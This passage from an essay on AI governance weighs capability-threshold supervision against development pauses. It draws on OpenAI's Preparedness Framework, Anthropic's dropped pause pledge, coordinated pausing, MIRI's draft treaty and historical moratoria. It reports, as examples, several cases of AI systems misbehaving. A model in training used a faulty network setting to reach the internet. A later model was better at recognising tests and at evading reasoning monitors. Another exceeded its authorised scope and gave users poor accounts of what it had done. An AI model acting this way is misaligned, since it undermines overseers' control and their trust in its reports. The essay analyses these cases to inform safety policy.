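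The margin should also allow for the time between tests. If a company tests every two months, a model could pass the warning level just after one test, and nobody would know until the next. The company then needs a margin of eight months instead of six, and the warning level falls from 35 to 25 per cent. If testers might also miss half of what a model can do, the warning level falls to 12.5 per cent.

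The growth rate may also change. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. If a similar change cut a doubling time of four months to two, the warning level for a six-month response would fall from 35 to 12.5 per cent. A supervisor should recalculate the warning level at every review.

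The calculation works only for capabilities that grow fairly smoothly. If a little extra training took lie reading from poor to excellent in a week, no margin would give six months' notice. Very early warnings also have a drawback, because they will sometimes be triggered by a capability that never reaches the limit. Companies should therefore respond to a warning by preparing, for example by building secure test environments, and should stop work only when the capability reaches the limit.

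### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good test of whether early limits bind a company, because OpenAI set the limits before its models came near them. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

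In cybersecurity, OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. In either case, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

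OpenAI begins with automated tests and chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its experts can investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides how to respond, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The High threshold can serve as part of the safety margin, since a model will normally reach it before the Critical threshold.

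The least precise term is the standard for safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say how low the probability of such harm must be. When the current version came out, the blog ailabwatch called it clearly better than the old one in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, but concluded that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment".

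#### What happened when Astra reached it

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and allowed the rest to continue.

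On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other tasks that engineers had not yet moved to more secure environments. Smaller training runs continued, so Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a pause in "some aspects of AI training".

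OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

| What the framework provides | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| At Critical, halt further development until the company has specified adequate standards | Paused some training and some work on Astra, and continued work that met its new controls |
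| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a revision on 18 August, and judged Astra by the existing thresholds on 1 September |
| At Critical, have adequate safeguards during development | Isolated its research systems, restricted network access and extended monitoring |
| Before deployment, reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently | Announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |

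OpenAI can argue that it kept to the halt clause. In early August it had neither ruled out nor confirmed the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed that level it had specified stronger standards. On this reading, the clause never required a halt, because the company identified the capability and approved the safeguards in the same announcement. A company that decides when to make the finding can avoid a halt by finishing its preparations first.

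The two-week pause is also weak evidence that the clause had any effect. In its August account, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. In September it described the pause only as a response to the break-in. OpenAI might have stopped the same training even without its framework.

OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not seem to have done so in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that the company was rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical. OpenAI had had about six months since its first High model, which was the warning in the lead-time calculation, so its response either took longer than that or started too late.

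The framework still made OpenAI's engineers look for a particular capability and gave the company a reason to announce what they found. The new controls also required a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much as the activity it monitors. The framework left OpenAI to decide when to stop, how much to stop and when to restart.

A smaller rule that OpenAI introduced that summer is better designed. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Critical clause, by contrast, let much of the work continue because Astra's level was uncertain. A supervisor could write this stricter default into the capability rule, so that a company that could not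 rule out the Critical level would have to stop after a week.

#### Tests that reach their ceiling

Astra's results also show how hard it is to measure a capability near a limit. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. The company built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and asked experts to test Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

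OpenAI's evidence about safeguards was less conclusive. In a set of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 per cent got past Astra's own training, and OpenAI relies on other layers of safeguards to catch them. Without a numerical standard, nobody outside the company can say whether the layers together were sufficient.

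The framework also has no level above Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is Critical in cybersecurity as well, so further progress in hacking no longer triggers anything new. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suggested that a further level might be useful. He also cited OpenAI's findings that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning, both of which make its test results harder to trust.

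GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released at the High threshold for self-improvement. The Critical threshold has two signs. One is a superhuman research agent. The other is that AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI itself calls the second sign a lagging indicator, so it cannot provide a warning. If OpenAI waited 12 weeks to be sure, three more generations of models could appear before it had to halt.

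### September and the shelved release

On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This pause was broader than the one in August, and its trigger was an event rather than a capability threshold. According to IT之家, OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research task's output within 35 seconds of an order. A supervisor's order to halt only works if the company can carry it out quickly, so any fixed response depends on such equipment.

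In late September the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI withheld the model because of how it behaved, although a less capable model with the same faults might have done less damage. A framework built only on capability thresholds could have missed the problem, so a supervisor also needs thresholds for behaviour.

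OpenAI has since moved towards such a system. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued on 28 September that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The ideal is a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. This would reverse the burden of proof, because a model stays at its current stage until someone has made the case for the next one, although the company still reviews its own case.

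OpenAI resumed training its most capable models after cutting their internet access. It says that the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic had given a similar reason for weakening its own pledge seven months earlier.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

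Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, which Transformer reported under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". If one careful developer stops, the company argued, the others continue, and the developers with the weakest safeguards may end up leading the field. Anthropic would then lose its influence by pausing, without making anyone safer. Critics answer that the pledge was supposed to withstand competition, since a company with no rivals would find it easy to wait.

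Both arguments have merit, but making the pause depend on a significant lead greatly weakens the old promise. Dario Amodei wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a significant lead means six months, Anthropic would almost never have one, so the pause would almost never apply.

OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI could therefore still weaken its safeguards in response to a less careful company, though not to that company's level.

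#### Pausing without a pledge

Anthropic's conduct later in the year was more cautious than its policy required. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic still considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But on 31 August, the company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

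On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* adds that Anthropic had moved more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work. The company had also begun waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors.

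If rivals' capabilities double every four months, they grow by about 30 per cent in six weeks. Anthropic accepted this disadvantage after dropping its pledge, while OpenAI had a halt clause and interpreted it generously. In both companies, the managers' view of the danger seems to have mattered more than the written rule. But outsiders cannot plan around a manager's judgement, and another manager might judge differently.

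Amodei seems to agree that goodwill is not enough. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This fits Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, because a legal rule would also stop its American rivals.

### Coordinated pausing

A law is not the only way to make competitors stop together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that begins with tests for dangerous capabilities:

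1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. The developers study the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it has met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme addresses the problem that led Anthropic to change its policy. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by three months. If it pauses alone for six months, it ends up three months behind, so it has a strong reason not to find a dangerous capability. If both companies pause, it keeps its lead and loses only time. Every company would still prefer not to stop, so some incentive to hide a bad result remains, but it is weaker.

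Alaga and Schuett described four ways a pause could work. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement to pause. They could hire a single auditor to test everyone's models and promise to pause when any model failed. A government could also make both the tests and the pauses compulsory.

#### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to delay new models. American antitrust law bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and this one looks much like a cartel that restricts output. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies could charge more for existing ones in the meantime. Small developers might also suspect that the leading companies had chosen thresholds that suited themselves.

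A safety purpose does not automatically make an agreement between competitors lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional association's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could argue that their case differs because their halt is temporary, relies on a published test and responds to a specific danger, but they would still take a legal risk each time they stopped.

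The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that decides by itself to pause after reading about a rival's test makes no agreement, although a court might infer one if all the companies had discussed pausing beforehand. A shared auditor keeps the companies from exchanging secrets directly, but their promise to stop is still an agreement between competitors. A legal duty to pause is safest because the companies are obeying the government. Congress could also exempt a narrow agreement from antitrust law, for instance one that covered only training and testing, lasted at most 90 days without official approval, and did not involve prices.

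#### Agreeing on the threshold

The companies would also need a common measure. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building models beyond each threshold. For the first, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

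OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a company can calculate it early in training.

Perplexity would make a poor trigger by itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A common auditor could partly fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring prediction per character, since models divide text into pieces of different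 sizes. That would still not show whether a model could break into a computer. OpenAI has also left open who would enforce the thresholds.

#### An early limit that starts a moratorium

Coordinated pausing combines an early limit with a moratorium, which writers on AI policy usually treat as alternatives. Developers agree on a forbidden capability level before any model reaches it, and research continues under supervision unless a model fails the test for that level. If one does, a defined class of work stops at every company until the agreed conditions are met.

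For example, suppose five companies agree to stop training models on recorded interviews once any model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly on a lie-detection test. One company's model scores 96 in March. All five stop that training but continue to work on medical models, translation and everything else. They resume it once an auditor confirms that each company can prevent its models from judging people in video calls. If the companies had agreed to stop all training instead, they would have reason to argue over every test result.

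False alarms would be disruptive, because one wrong result would stop everyone. If the five companies each tested four models a year, and each test had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. The agreement could therefore require only a week's pause at first, while a second evaluator retested the model. If the two tests' errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm leading to a long pause would fall below 1 per cent a year. The evaluators would need to use different methods, or they might both make the same mistake.

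## Choosing between supervision and a pause

A pause that begins with a failed test works only if the test reveals the danger while developers can still stop. Many people who want an immediate moratorium doubt that a test would reveal it in time. Supporters of supervision doubt that anyone could enforce a moratorium, or think it would mean giving up too much.

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, and that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies.

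### The case for a pause

MIRI's researchers argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Engineers can't write a goal into a model's weights, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. Developers still can't reliably stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, which should be a far easier problem. A supervisor can't require companies to use a safety method that doesn't exist.

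A supervisor who grants licences can refuse them until developers show that their systems are safe. This works if the supervisor can recognise a bad safety argument. Scher and colleagues think regulators know no more than the companies about aligning advanced AI, so a regulator might approve a system just because it passed its tests.

The case for a pause also depends on how the time would be used. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* quotes Dario Amodei's view that "an extra year or two", spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of what slower development would allow, including better ways to see what happens inside models and more practice for independent auditors. Critics answer that researchers learn most from the newest models. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes a commentator who used to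 think a delay was pointless but has since seen AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers. Researchers can get more done in six months with such agents, but the agents exist only because development continued.

The second argument is that nobody could undo the harm. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that governments accept nothing close to that risk from nuclear power. But whether to pause depends on how much a pause would lower the risk. Suppose a two-year pause forgoes two years of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 1,000 years of them. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 2/1,000, or 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would destroy only 50 years of benefits, the pause must lower the probability by more than four points.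 Someone who expects a catastrophe to mean extinction will therefore accept almost any pause that lowers the risk at all. But a pause that gave the lead to a less careful developer could raise the risk, and then the size of the harm would be a reason not to pause.

Finally, supervisors may be too slow. Capabilities have recently doubled about every four months, while most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would not take effect for 18 months. Scher and colleagues add that developers must stop before they train a dangerous system, because once one exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains such systems. This is a good argument for acting early, but a moratorium also needs inspectors, who would have to cover the whole world.

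### The case for supervision

Supervision keeps the benefits of new models. A halt could preserve some of them, since the draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and would encourage research on applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. But the world would lose whatever more capable general models might have done, which could include much of the progress people hope for in medicine. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with losses to industry and financial markets.

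Supervision also requires less enforcement than a pause. A government can enforce a ban on lie reading by inspecting its own police, but to enforce the treaty it would have to track chips and researchers in every country. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse such powers. They answer that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, which they consider a far greater threat to freedom. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Otherwise, people would live under surveillance for decades to prevent something that was not about to happen.

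The third advantage is that a country can start without its rivals. A country that bans lie reading gets the benefit of honest job interviews whether or not other countries ban it too. A pause depends more on other countries taking part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

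Supervision loses its advantage over a pause when the harm crosses borders. If a system built anywhere could kill everyone, good supervision in one country protects its citizens no better than a pause there would. Supporters of supervision then have to show that they can get rivals to adopt it too, or that such a system is unlikely.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a halt with three other paths. Under a halt, they rated the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low, and the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium. Under light government intervention, they rated loss of control and misuse as high, and war and lock-in as medium. These ratings are the judgements of two supporters of a halt, who concede that it is difficult to implement and not a complete strategy. None of the four paths is supervision by a strong national body with power to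 license models and stop training, so the comparison counts against weak regulation more than against supervision.

### What inspectors would have to verify

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

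To enforce these limits, inspectors would monitor every group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner of 16 unmonitored chips could hardly break the main ban.

But the number of operations needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a run would need 27 times fewer operations, and the same 16 chips could finish in 27 days what takes them two years today. This is why the drafters would also restrict research.

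#### Controlled and prohibited research

The restrictions cover four kinds of work: better methods of training general-purpose systems, training methods that could evade monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. An international body would classify each activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if governments monitored it and made it available for review. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

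The treaty therefore provides for supervision as well as a moratorium. The international body could move a line of research from one list to the other without a new treaty, which would make mistakes easier to correct. The same power would let officials ban a whole field by reclassifying it, so they would need to publish their reasons for each decision as far as security allows.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) leaves open which research to ban and asks how governments could check that nobody is doing it. Checking is difficult because early experiments need little equipment. He cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Testing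 whether an idea works at full scale needs far more chips, which are easier to detect.

The researchers are easier to track. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number who matter at the frontier. He expects that making the work a crime would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative.

He lists 28 measures, most for detecting breaches and a few for preventing them. For secret projects, he trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most. At known companies, he favours software that reads research code and reports only suspected breaches. Inspectors could also check whether permitted training runs use any method that was unknown before the ban, since a team that had made a discovery on a few hidden chips would want a large data centre to exploit it. He also suggests research into lie detection, to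 make interviews with scientists and officials more credible. A ban on official use of lie detection would therefore need an exception for a moratorium's inspectors.

| Instrument | What an inspector must establish | Hardest breach to find |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | Nobody uses the capability in a forbidden way | Secret use by the inspector's own government |
| Supervised development | Known companies follow the rules on training and testing | Work that a company leaves out of its records |
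| Halt to large training runs | No run anywhere exceeds the limit | A secret data centre |
| Halt to research | Nobody anywhere tests forbidden ideas | A few people with eight chips |

A pause also tolerates fewer breaches than supervision does. A ban on lie reading still does good if inspectors catch 90 per cent of offenders, but a halt to superintelligence fails if one secret project succeeds. Small hidden projects would probably progress slowly while humans do the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a hidden project will need only chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He is uncertain how easy verification would be.

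A halt to data centre construction is easier to check because building sites are visible, but it takes effect late. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. A banker told NDTV that data centres already under construction should keep frontier development on course through 2028.

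### Why one developer will not pause alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief in the industry that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk going first. A small game with invented payoffs shows why.

Two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. If both pause or both continue, they share it equally. If only one continues, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. A developer that pauses loses 1 from the delay. An accident would harm them both, and each expects to lose 1 from accidents if both pause, 3 if only one continues and 4 if both continue. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

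| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, −2 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −2 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

A penalty can change this. If B pauses, A gains 2 by continuing, so the expected penalty must be at least 2. The actual penalty must then be at least 4 if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and at least 10, the value of the whole market, if the chance is 20 per cent. A moratorium with weak inspection therefore needs penalties so large that perhaps no government could impose them.

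The game also changes if the developers believe the danger is greater. Suppose each expects to lose 6 from accidents when one continues and 7 when both do. If B pauses, A now gets only 2 by continuing, so it prefers to pause and get 3. If B continues, A gets −5 by pausing and −2 by continuing, so it still continues. Each developer will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and inspectors can create that trust even without large penalties. MIRI's hope that leaders would agree to a halt once they understood the risk depends on this kind of change.

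#### The same problem with a limit on use

Suppose instead that both companies have developed lie reading and promise not to sell it to employers. Sales to employers are worth 4 in total. If only one company sells, it keeps the full amount, and if both sell, they share it. Public anger reduces each company's payoff by 1.5 if one of them sells and by 3 if both do.

| | B keeps the promise | B sells |
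|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 0, 0 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| **A sells** | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

Each company does better by selling, whatever the other does, so a voluntary limit on use is as unstable as a voluntary pause. Supervision has a milder version of this problem when it takes a lot of resources. For example, OpenAI's monitoring takes computing power that a rival without such monitoring could use for training.

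A government can limit employers' use of lie-detection software more easily than military use of autonomous weapons. It can fine an employer in its jurisdiction for buying the software, even from a foreign company. It has no such power over another country's army, so a limit on military use is about as hard to sustain as a pause.

### What models of AI races find

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a more general version of this game. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, but the less careful the winner is, the more likely a disaster. In the model, the danger grows as the teams become more hostile to each other, and usually as their number increases. It shrinks when ability matters much more than the time a team can save by being careless.

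They also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that is slightly behind can see how much care it has to give up to win. Supervisors need the same information, but they could collect each company's test results without publishing a ranking before release.

The Anh Han and three colleagues asked when regulation helps, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their model, careless developers work *s* times as fast as careful ones but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever does better. When developers can win the race quickly and the prize is large, two results follow:

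- Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.
- Carelessness still spreads if *p* is less than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, because developers then choose to be careless although all of them would do better by taking care. Below 33 per cent, a safety rule does more harm than good, and above 78 per cent, developers take care without one. In long races, the researchers found conditions in which society would gain from more risk-taking. In a 2022 paper, the same group found that binding promises, with penalties only for those who break them, could avoid the harm of over-regulation in short races.

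Nobody can measure *p* or *s* for a real AI race, so the percentages are only an illustration. In the model, setbacks also mainly harm the developers. The group got similar results when setbacks hit all the developers together, but if the public bore most of the harm, it would want regulation at a much lower risk.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread.

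The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was voluntary and short. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their conclusions into guidelines in 1976. Laboratories had to use one of four levels of physical containment and, for riskier work, bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment. Scientists learned over time that most of the research was less dangerous than they had feared, and the NIH began to relax the rules in 1978.

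Berg's group called for a pause on particular experiments, rather than all genetics research, to allow time to work out precautions. AI developers could follow part of this example by postponing fully automated AI research until they had tested ways to monitor and stop it.

AI research also lacks other conditions that helped restrain the biologists. They could weaken their bacteria, while AI developers have no equally dependable way to make an escaped model harmless. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure from competition with Airbus. Even in biology the restraint was incomplete, since the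 Soviet Union was starting a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

### Gain-of-function research

The disputed kind of gain-of-function research makes a virus more infectious or deadly, often to learn how a pandemic might begin. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The decision at first affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten.

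The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. A panel at the health department would weigh the risks and benefits of any project likely to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous before the project was funded. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years. Critics complained that it worked in secret and that the funding agencies, which decided which projects to refer, interpreted the criteria too narrowly.

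A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. He also ordered them to stop funding such work in China and in countries with inadequate oversight. The September 2025 deadline for the replacement passed without a new policy. The United States had gone from a pause to supervision and back to a pause, partly because many politicians had lost confidence in the supervision.

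The most useful lesson for AI is probably that a supervisor needs to find cases itself. If AI companies decided which projects were dangerous enough to refer, a review panel might also see very few. The form of the pause is a less useful model, because a halt to federal grants would hardly affect frontier companies. Dangerous research is hard to define in both fields, since the same experiment can help to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a new training method can improve a medical model or speed up the race to superintelligence.

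### What researchers and the public say they prefer

For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Seventy per cent disagreed that AGI research should stop until there is a way to "fully control" such systems safely. But 77 per cent gave designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits a higher priority than pursuing AGI directly. The majority view was therefore closer to supervision than to a moratorium.

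The word "fully" sets a standard that perhaps no technology meets, so some respondents who opposed a halt might have accepted one with an easier condition. About three quarters of the respondents also thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, which makes a halt seem less urgent. They answered before the incidents and capability gains of 2026, so their views may have changed.

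A larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One question asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change affected all projects equally. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Most did not want to slow down, even though the assumption removes the fear of losing to a rival. Scher and colleagues cite another result, that 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

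The American public is more worried. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a poll in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right speed and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of adults from Ipsos' standing panel, in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

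None of these questions asked people to choose between supervision and a pause. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could want either, and both are meant to keep AI under human control. A pollster could ask whether companies should "continue developing more powerful AI under inspectors who can stop unsafe projects" or "stop developing it until independent scientists agree it is safe". Asking half the sample to assume that China would do the same would show how much people's answers depend on what rivals do.

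Politicians are also divided. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 British members of Parliament and peers want a law against developing superintelligence and an international agreement to prevent it. It predicts that governments will accept higher economic costs once they see AI as a security matter. That could make a pause more likely, but security agencies might equally decide that their country has to stay ahead.

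### Preparing to slow down later

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, asks only for an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, not for a pause or slower development. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time".

The letter had 1,224 signatures when it appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to a count from that first evening, which thezvi reproduces, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of the Google group's. These percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The letter therefore shows that many senior people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, are concerned, but it doesn't show what most employees think.

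Asking only for preparation made the statement easier to sign, because employees who think a slowdown is premature can agree with those who want one immediately. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the wording hides how serious the danger is, and that security measures and stronger oversight would do little against a system that was improving itself. thezvi agreed with some of this but thought the signatures justified the ambiguity. Barnett and Scher had asked for something similar in 2025, an "Off Switch" consisting of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They thought even people who saw no need for a halt should want it.

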